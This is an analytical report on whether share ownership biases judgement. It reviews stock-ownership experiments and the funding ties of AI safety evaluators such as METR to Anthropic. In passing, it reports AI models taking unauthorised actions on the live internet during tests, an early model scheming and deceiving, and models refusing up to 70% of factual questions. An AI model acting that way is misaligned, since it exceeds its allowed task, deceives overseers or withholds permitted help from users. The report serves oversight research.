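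Ownership can also make people value something more highly before they learn anything about it, which economists call the endowment effect. In another of the experiments, participants received one of two phone chargers. They wanted an average of $34.47 to give up their own charger but would pay only $28.93 for one they did not own. This gap roughly doubled when participants saw good customer reviews and disappeared when they saw bad ones. The initial gap favours the owned product, but it is a difference in trading prices, which can differ from how good people think the product is.

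### Twenty dollars of Starbucks stock

*Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership* (Bernard, Cade and Hodge, 2018) tested whether shareholders judge their own company too kindly, a question more directly relevant to research bias. The participants were 280 business students at three American universities.

Each student received $20 of stock. About half received Starbucks stock, and the rest received stock in Microsoft, Procter & Gamble or 3M. Bernard and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and methods with a journal in advance.

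About three months later, the students answered questions about Starbucks. One question asked how likely they were to vote for a $15 minimum wage, which would probably have reduced the company's profits. The table shows how far the Starbucks shareholders' answers differed from the other students', in standard deviations. A positive number means the shareholders' answers were more favourable to Starbucks.

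| Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expects Starbucks to beat earnings forecasts | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| Confidence in the accuracy of its accounts | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Opposition to the minimum wage rise | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| General good feeling towards the company | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Own spending on its products | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Discomfort at voting against its interests | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and one significant result is unsurprising among so many comparisons. The shareholders reported more discomfort at the thought of voting against the company, but on average they were no less willing to do it. Stock seemed to increase opposition to the minimum wage among US nationals, by about 16 points more on a 100-point scale than among other students. This was also one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

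The experiment could have missed a small bias. For earnings expectations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.22 standard deviations. It should be somewhat wider, because at two of the universities whole workgroups received the same stock, and classmates who work together may influence each other's answers.

Even the top of that interval is much smaller than the association in the study of 509 trials. If a yes-or-no judgement would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would make it favourable about 59% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.4. An odds ratio of 3.5 would require 78%. But $20 of stock in a huge company is a very weak incentive, since a student would gain only $1 if Starbucks' shares rose by 5%.

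Bernard and colleagues contrast their results with earlier laboratory experiments, in which people who held stock for a few minutes made biased forecasts of earnings and risk. They suggest that students may already have had firm opinions about a company as familiar as Starbucks. If so, ownership might matter more for a new drug or an obscure start-up, which people know less about.

### Votes and political views

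Stock had clearer effects on political views. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018; journal version 2019) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive financial assets before the March 2015 election. The assets were worth about $50 or $100 and tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies or market indices. Participants could trade them weekly for up to seven weeks. They answered questions about politics in separate surveys, which they did not connect with the investment study.

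The assets reduced the vote for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, by 4 to 5 percentage points from 36% in the control group. They increased the vote for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart the talks, by 4 to 6 points from 25%.

Moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so participants might have voted for whatever would help their investments. To check this, Jha and Shayo randomly chose some participants to cash out before the election. The effect was at least as strong among these people, who no longer had money at stake. Assets worth $50 were also almost as effective as assets worth $100. These comparisons use smaller groups, so they are less certain than the main result, but they suggest that self-interest was not the main cause.

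A better explanation may be that participants learned to think about the economic cost of the conflict. Those with assets predicted better economic results from a peace agreement, followed financial news more, and were more likely to know how the stock market had done. The effects on voting intentions lasted at least a year. This is causal evidence that holding stock can change someone's judgement on an important question, but it is not evidence of bias, because people who had learned more about the economy may have judged the question better than before.

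In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave people from a national sample in England money to invest over six weeks. Of the participants, 62% had never invested in stocks before. Investing in stocks moved participants to the right on questions of merit and personal responsibility. In a 2017 draft, they also reported greater support for privatising national insurance and for letting people invest their own savings in the stock market.

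The English and Israeli results conflict less than they seem to. Left and right in Israel divide mainly over the Palestinians, and on economic policy the Israeli participants also moved slightly to the right, if at all. But neither result shows whether investors favour the companies whose stock they own. Someone who comes to trust markets after six weeks of trading might be just as critical of a company's drug as before.

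### Fossil-fuel stock and support for climate action

In *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested self-interest more directly by giving Americans stakes on opposite sides of an issue. They recruited 3,806 adults in the autumn of 2024 and invited 2,406 of them, chosen at random, to trade energy stocks for six weeks. About half started with stock in renewable-energy companies and half with stock in fossil-fuel companies such as Exxon Mobil. Most portfolios were worth $50 or $100, but a fifth had no real value.

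Strict climate policies would tend to help renewable-energy companies and hurt fossil-fuel companies. If owners adopted whatever views suited their shares, support for climate action should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second. Instead it rose in both:

| Starting portfolio | Change in support for climate action, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 0.089 standard deviations |
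| Fossil fuels | 0.057 |
| No real value | 0.035 (could be chance) |

Hanlon and colleagues attribute the increase to learning and conclude that motivated beliefs are unlikely to explain it. People with portfolios read more financial news and knew more about the companies' emissions. Eight months later the effect had roughly halved.

Self-interest could still have influenced the fossil-fuel owners, even though their support for climate action rose. They could have learned something that made them much more supportive, while their shares made them slightly less so. The gap between the two groups of owners is a better measure, because both had the chance to learn. It was 0.032 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.08, so owners may have leaned slightly towards their own side, or not at all. For comparison, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on most of the questions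 was roughly one standard deviation.

The final gap may understate the influence of ownership, because participants could trade between the two kinds of stock from the fourth week. Those who began with renewable energy stock ended with nearly 40% of their money in fossil fuels. But in a survey just before this trading began, the gap was also small and could have been due to chance.

Hanlon and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments in Israel and Mexico, in which investing increased people's general trust in others, and a 2026 analysis in which British participants became more likely to vote to remain in the European Union. These studies also measured broad attitudes, not judgements about a company whose shares the participants owned.

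### An assigned side instead of shares

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found bias towards a particular party. They assigned people to one side of a valuation, so their experiment tested the effect of a role, not of shares. Participants made some judgements to state publicly and others to keep private, with a clear incentive to make the private ones accurate.

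Participants' private estimates of a company's value were biased in the same direction as their public ones, even though they were paid for accurate private estimates. If they had exaggerated only to please the side they represented, the payment should have removed the bias from their private estimates. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased estimates.

This matters for the study of 509 trials because most of the shareholders were probably company employees, who worked for the company as well as owning its shares. The experiment supports the idea that financial relationships can bias sincere people, but it doesn't estimate how much bias owning shares would add.

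### Applying the results to professionals

None of these experiments gave scientists stock in a company and then asked them to assess its product. Someone could run such an experiment fairly easily, for example by giving half of a group of statisticians $1,000 of a company's stock and asking all of them to analyse the same trial data. Until someone does, applying the existing results to researchers involves some guesswork.

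The most obvious difference is the size of the stakes. A $100 portfolio was about 5% of the median American participant's liquid assets, so it was not trivial, but a founder's shares may be worth more than everything else the founder owns. In both the Israeli and American experiments, $50 and $100 portfolios had similar effects. This doesn't show that larger stakes would have no more effect, since both sums are tiny compared with the fortunes some inventors have made from their companies.

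Participants also had little or no power to raise the value of what they owned. In the updating task, a false estimate could not change a price and might cost the participant a bonus. An investigator who owns shares in a start-up, however, can make money by choosing a weak comparator or overstating a result, and usually gets no direct payment for being right. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether ownership distorts people's honest beliefs than about whether it leads them to exaggerate. They found weak effects on beliefs about particular companies, but ownership could still have a much larger effect on what shareholders choose to study and publish.

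Professional experience might reduce the distortion of beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. Hirshman cites one study in which experienced sports card traders showed a weaker endowment effect, and another in which experienced investors still showed a clear one for newly issued shares. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals such as auditors are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, an expert's confidence in their own objectivity is poor evidence that they are objective.

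Self-interest also seems to affect doctors' other judgements. Carnegie Mellon University describes research, begun by the economist George Loewenstein, that found signs of motivated bias in how physicians judged conflict-of-interest policies, and similar but stronger signs among financial planners.

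## AI safety evaluations and the stakes behind them

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving the people they work for. Outside organisations test or review some of these models too. Many of the people who judge the results have a financial interest in the company, because they or their donors own shares in it. Nobody appears to have tested whether these interests change their conclusions. It is also harder than in medicine to tell which conclusion a shareholder would want.

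### Who evaluates AI models and what they hold

Each leading company has its own safety staff, who typically receive part of their pay in equity. They resemble the drug-company scientists with stock plans who probably made up most of the shareholders in the study of 509 trials. But the people who run the tests do not usually decide whether to release a model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, an institutional stake much like a university's in a start-up.

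Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to give some power to people with no financial stake in the company. A trust designed to have five financially disinterested trustees can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

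Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, relies mainly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists among its paid projects evaluation work for Elon Musk's xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, favours paying evaluators, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for an evaluation industry modelled on larger, established ones.

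Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said, when it announced this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the managers responsible for the account may care a great deal about keeping it.

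Government institutes are publicly funded. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In the United States, a criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, with an exemption for small holdings in listed companies. That exemption could cover Anthropic shares only once they started trading.

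### METR's donors and Anthropic's shares

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and named METR as an example. Critics replied that METR was not independent. In a social media post, kevinnbass (2026) claimed that METR depends on the foundation Good Ventures, and that most of Good Ventures' portfolio is Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion.

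Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic's announcement of its first major funding round, in May 2021, named Moskovitz among the investors, so the original purchase is not in doubt. The present size and ownership of the stake are less certain. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, gives total assets of $7.94 billion in 2024. If the foundation has since gained $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and its other assets have kept their value, the stock makes up about half of the total:

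7.7 ÷ (7.94 + 7.7) = 49%

The claim is therefore consistent with the figures, but a total from 2024 cannot confirm it. Private foundations list their investments in their annual tax returns, so if Good Ventures itself holds the shares, its return covering 2026 should show whether the claim is true.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) expects defenders to point out that some billionaires have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer prevents the donor from profiting privately, but it also ties the charity's budget more closely to the share price, which increases the indirect stake of any evaluator the charity funds.

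METR's list of named supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grantmaker that directs most of Good Ventures' giving. The list is incomplete and ends with "many others". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces two indirect connections between Coefficient Giving and METR. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the RAND money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

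Two of METR's named supporters have a more direct connection to Anthropic's early investors. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other is Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led an investment round in which Schmidt took part. If they have kept their shares, METR has an indirect stake in Anthropic even without any money from Good Ventures. It also gets money from sources with no obvious connection to Anthropic's investors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute.

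An indirect stake like this is probably a weak incentive. Suppose half of a foundation's assets are Anthropic shares, and a damning METR report lowers the share price by 10%. The foundation loses 5% of its assets. If it reduces all its grants in proportion, a $10 million grant to METR shrinks by $500,000. METR would lose much more if it offended the donor and got no grant, or if Anthropic stopped giving it access to models.

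Gyges also raises conflicts that don't involve shares. METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

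METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it discloses any conflict it cannot remove. It acknowledges the free tokens. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from AI company employees, within limits. METR has since tightened that rule and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. The new rule blocks the most direct way for employees' equity to fund METR, but it doesn't cover donations from a charity whose wealth came from an early investment.

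Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks METR and similar groups fail this test, and asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the companies' inspectors. Failing the test would mean that such an outsider would trust the groups' assessments less, but it wouldn't show that the assessments are biased.

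### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's published reviews are better evidence of how it behaves than its list of donors. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its review that May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

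In the autumn METR reviewed Anthropic's next report, from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk that models might act against their users' or developers' wishes. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low. In November METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

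The two organisations also described one number differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave a more reassuring impression than the private report would have, which medical researchers would call a gap between the result and the conclusion.

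These reviews are evidence against the claim that METR simply protects Anthropic. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion after criticising its reasoning, and companies can tolerate that kind of criticism most easily. A sceptic could say that METR is lenient about conclusions even though it is strict about details. The risk may also have really been low, in which case an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion. It would be much stronger evidence of independence if METR called a risk unacceptable shortly before a profitable release.

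### How a finding of danger affects a company

A shareholder in a drug company wants a trial to show that the drug works and is safe, but a shareholder in an AI company may have reason to want a safety evaluation to find either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. If evaluators find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company may have to delay the model or add safeguards that annoy customers. But the finding is also evidence to investors and governments that the model is extremely capable.

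How share ownership might bias a safety evaluation depends on the kind of danger reported. Customers will pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, so a shareholder might gain from a report that exaggerates this dangerous skill. A model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a worse product, so a shareholder might lose from an accurate report of that problem. Some findings combine the two. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, it showed both skill and a failure to stay within its task.

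Anthropic's conduct can be read either way. Mowshowitz lists the delay of Mythos and strict biological safeguards among decisions that cost the company a lot, and notes Amodei's remark that people could find an ulterior motive for each. The public figure on research speed doesn't fit a simple publicity motive well, since a company that wanted to impress investors would have preferred "roughly two". The lower-sounding wording would better suit a company worried about alarm or regulation.

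Evaluators can also have an interest in finding danger. METR exists because its donors think humanity could lose control of AI, and an evaluator that kept finding no risk might struggle to raise money. This interest conflicts with any indirect stake METR has in Anthropic's share price, unless alarming findings raise the price. kevinnbass argues both that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic and that the network around METR profits from fear of AI. By that argument, a reassuring review and an alarming one would both be signs of bias, so no review METR could write would count as evidence against the argument.

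Share prices could help settle the direction. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so economists can now measure how they move when an evaluator publishes, as Golec and Vernon did for FDA committee meetings. The main difficulty is that companies often publish safety findings on the day they release a model, and the release would usually move the price more. Reports published separately, like METR's November review, would give cleaner estimates.

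### Outcomes, access and publication

AI evaluators usually have no fixed primary outcome, which gives them much more freedom than drug trial investigators have. Someone testing whether a model can hack a server must decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, how long it can run and what success rate counts as dangerous. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An evaluator could accurately report either figure.

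Risk reports combine test scores, staff surveys and observations of models in use into a long argument that ends in a description of the risk, such as "very low". In this respect they are more like a review article or an opinion piece than a trial with one outcome, and they leave more room for an author's sympathies to influence the conclusion.

Companies also control what outside evaluators can examine and publish. An evaluator can study an unreleased model only with its developer's permission, whereas a doctor can buy most approved drugs from a pharmacy. Before their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, an evaluator who knows that the company has a veto may soften the wording before the company reads it.

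The November assessments had different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable commercial motive. But the redactions leave readers unable to check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusion, so outsiders would find it very hard to tell if an evaluator's judgement were biased.

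Evaluators also have few AI companies to study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are most of the leading American developers. An evaluator that loses the goodwill of one of them may lose a quarter of the companies it studies. Medical researchers, by contrast, can compare hundreds of trials from dozens of sponsors.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

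The closest thing to a comparison of the same product under different owners came in mid-2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, publishing the results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them. It also reported that they were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which prevented errors but made them less useful.

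Neither company simply declared its own models safer. Each also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be fair, or at least to avoid harsh criticism.

An exercise of this kind can in principle separate an evaluator's bias from its general strictness and from real differences between models. Suppose that both companies rate both models for danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

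| Evaluator | Rating of Claude | Rating of GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 5 |

Anthropic rates Claude one point safer than GPT, and OpenAI rates it one point more dangerous. The difference between these gaps is two points:

(4 − 5) − (6 − 5) = −2

Both evaluators contribute to that difference, so on average each rates its own model one point too high. This holds regardless of which model is safer or whether one company gives higher ratings in general. Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different sponsors uses the same logic.

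The results of the real exercise can't be used for this calculation because each company used its own tests. A company may have trained its models to avoid the failures it tests for, in which case they would do better on those tests even if everyone scored the answers honestly. Both companies would need to run the same agreed set of tests on both sets of models.

Other disagreements about a single model have similar problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Epoch AI, which had built the test with OpenAI's money, measured about 10% for the version released the following April. OpenAI's figure was higher, as one would expect from bias, and Epoch AI published its much lower figure despite the funding. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 on a different set of problems, apparently with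 more computing power.

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. Apollo's verdict was stricter than Anthropic's, but they were judging different versions, and Anthropic published the criticism itself.

### A feasible experiment

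Bak-Coleman has mapped the money and staff that connect AI companies, charities and evaluators. The map shows how common these ties are, but not whether evaluators with ties reach different conclusions from those without. An observational study could compare every published judgement of the same model version by evaluators with and without a stake in its developer. There are probably too few such judgements to give a useful answer, and most of the evaluators with direct stakes would be the developer's own employees.

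Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can buy its shares and give them to participants in an experiment. They could recruit 160 professional evaluators and randomly give half of them $1,000 of Anthropic stock and the other half $1,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Each evaluator would read 20 transcripts of AI models at work, ten from Claude and ten from other companies' models, with the developer named. The unit of analysis would be one evaluator's judgement of one transcript. The outcome, fixed in advance, would be whether the evaluator thought the behaviour serious enough to delay a release.

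The study would compare how each group judges Claude transcripts relative to the others. Suppose that people with the fund want a delay for 50% of the Claude transcripts and 50% of the others, while people with Anthropic stock want one for 40% and 50%. The stock has then made them 10 percentage points more lenient towards Claude. Random assignment rules out reverse causation, and the other companies' transcripts show whether the stock made people more lenient about AI in general. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires roughly 800 judgements for each of the four combinations of asset and transcript type, or 160 people reading 20 transcripts each. If the stock made people harsher towards Claude, that would suggest they thought alarming findings were good for the share price.

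Another group could test indirect stakes. The researchers might promise each evaluator's employer a donation whose size depends on Anthropic's share price six months later. The evaluators would own no shares, but their organisation would receive a little more money if the company did well. Critics say METR is in this position.

This experiment would use small stakes, as the earlier stock experiments did, and it could not show whether shareholders pick easier tests or leave reports unpublished.

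### Medical findings that might apply

Nejstgaard and colleagues found that a funder's control over a study seems to matter more than its money, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI evaluations. Applying it assumes that control works the same way whatever the product, by letting a company shape what gets measured and published. That assumption is fairly safe, since the power to redact or veto a report is the same for a drug as for an AI model. The finding suggests that the terms of METR's access to Anthropic deserve at least as much attention as the shares held by METR's donors.

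The medical evidence of gaps between results and conclusions may also apply to AI safety evaluations if evaluators have as much freedom in their wording as researchers writing up trials and reviews, and they seem to have more. The direction of the slant is harder to infer from medicine, because it depends on the company gaining from reassurance. This is plausible when the question is whether a model disobeys its users, but doubtful when the question is whether it is dangerously skilled.

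Pham-Kanter's results for FDA committees weakly suggest that an exclusive tie to one company may bias judgment more than ties to several, although the difference could easily have been chance. If the same is true of AI safety evaluations, an evaluator whose donors hold only Anthropic shares should be more lenient towards Anthropic than towards its rivals. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so researchers could look for this pattern in its reports as it publishes more of them.

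The odds ratio of about 3.5 for authors' stock ownership is at most a reason to worry about safety staff paid in equity. It cannot be applied to METR, whose possible stake is through its donors, because none of the medical studies measured whether researchers' conclusions differ when their donors own the shares.

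## AI safety advocacy by people and groups that depend on AI stock

Advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public to act on the risks of AI. Other researchers can check an evaluator's finding by retesting the model, but they can't check a call for slower AI development this way. They can only infer bias from the positions advocates take or avoid, and people who own no AI stock take many of the same positions.

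### Two opposed predictions

Owning shares in an AI company might soften an advocate's criticism of it. For example, a safety researcher with $2 million of Anthropic stock might condemn a reckless release by OpenAI but keep quiet about a similar one by Anthropic.

Alternatively, owning shares in an AI company might encourage people to raise alarm about AI and support regulation that favours the company. A company worth $1 trillion could easily afford $50 million of safety tests for each new model, but a law requiring them could keep a start-up out of the market. Shareholders in the large company might therefore gain if public fear led to such a law.

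The prediction that owning stock softens people's criticism of their own company would look wrong if people with large stakes criticised it as often and as specifically as equally well-informed people without stakes. The prediction that owning stock makes people more alarmed about AI would look wrong if shareholders were no more alarmed than similar people without shares, or if they backed rules that cost their company more than its rivals.

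A shareholder could also warn about AI in general while avoiding criticism of the company whose stock they own. We therefore can't learn much about bias from a single statement unless we know what the same person would have said without the shares.

### The employee letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

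Some of the signatories had a lot of equity. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. Their whole stake was worth about $140 billion (112 ÷ 0.8) at that price, and they would keep $28 billion of it. Many of the other signatories probably own some stock, but the letter gives only their employers, and the amounts are unknown.

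Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask of how many people signed at each company:

| Employer | Signatories | Employees | Percentage who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn. Google's percentage is probably too high, because its total seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google.

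Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This fits the alarm prediction if slower development would help Anthropic more than its rivals, but nobody can tell whether it would. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from competitors or delay the products that justify their share prices. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic hired more people who already worried about AI.

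The letter is also a poor test of the softening prediction, because signers did not have to criticise their own company. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter "softpedaling" and said it should have mentioned an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter that included the word "stop". Employees might have refused to sign the stronger version because they disagreed with it, or because they had too much to lose.

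People who sign a mild letter may hold stronger views than it expresses. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, includes Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic. Coxon resigned in September and called for a pause in development.

### Warnings before the share sales

That same month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies needed to raise money and planned to list their shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

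Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, for example in war. If she is right, alarm about the future can soften criticism of what a company sells today.

Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. That history is evidence that the coming share sale did not create its position, but it doesn't rule out the influence of equity, which the founders have owned throughout. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay because it can cost a company money.

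Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. The warning is weak evidence for the alarm prediction, because companies have a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks whether or not doing so helps sell shares.

The best evidence would come from the details of the rules each company supports. Researchers could list every provision Anthropic has backed or opposed, then ask outside economists to estimate what each would cost Anthropic and its competitors. The alarm prediction would fail if Anthropic has often backed the provisions that hurt it most.

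### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

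The lobbying charge matters for the alarm prediction because, if it is true, owning Anthropic stock does not simply make people favour regulation. It could still make them favour only regulation that suits Anthropic, which the signatories accuse of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

The statement's website lists the signatories' jobs but not their financial holdings. Several founded other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Any shares they hold in those companies could give them a reason to criticise Anthropic. But ties to a competitor don't always make people more critical. FDA committee members with such ties were, if anything, slightly more likely to vote for a product. Many other signatories are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers with no obvious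 commercial interest, and they endorsed the same wording.

None of the people named on the site lists Anthropic as an employer. The softening prediction implies this, but few people publicly denounce their employer even if they own no stock in it. The statement would count against the prediction if some signatories, or the organisations they run, depended on Anthropic's share price, but it is unclear whether any do.

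### The break with the safety movement

The statement was part of a wider split. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how prominent people in AI safety turned against Anthropic, which they had long regarded as an ally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

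Adler is also hard to classify as a friend or an enemy of the company. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that supported the July letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Four months before the break became so public, his organisation and Anthropic's chief executive were on the same side. It is unclear whether Adler still holds OpenAI stock or whether Coxon held Anthropic stock when he resigned.

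Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded, has directed more than $8 billion to AI safety and other causes since 2014. Pollard reports that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally. An AI safety group that relies on their money may have an indirect stake in Anthropic, as METR may through other donors. Nobody has published a list of which critics and defenders of Anthropic have such funding.

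The prediction that dependence on AI stock softens criticism fits the years before the split fairly well. Fortune (2026) notes that researchers who resigned from AI companies in protest had mostly criticised OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided such criticism. The prediction fits 2026 less well, because criticism grew even though the share sale made any Anthropic stake easier to turn into cash and so gave people who depended on one more reason to be careful. Either the critics had little money at stake or their concerns outweighed their financial interest.

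Anthropic's conduct may explain both periods without equity playing a role. Safety researchers had reason to be lenient with a company that promised to pause if its models became too dangerous, and to criticize it when it dropped that promise. Coxon similarly said in Fortune that the staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

### Equity that buys silence

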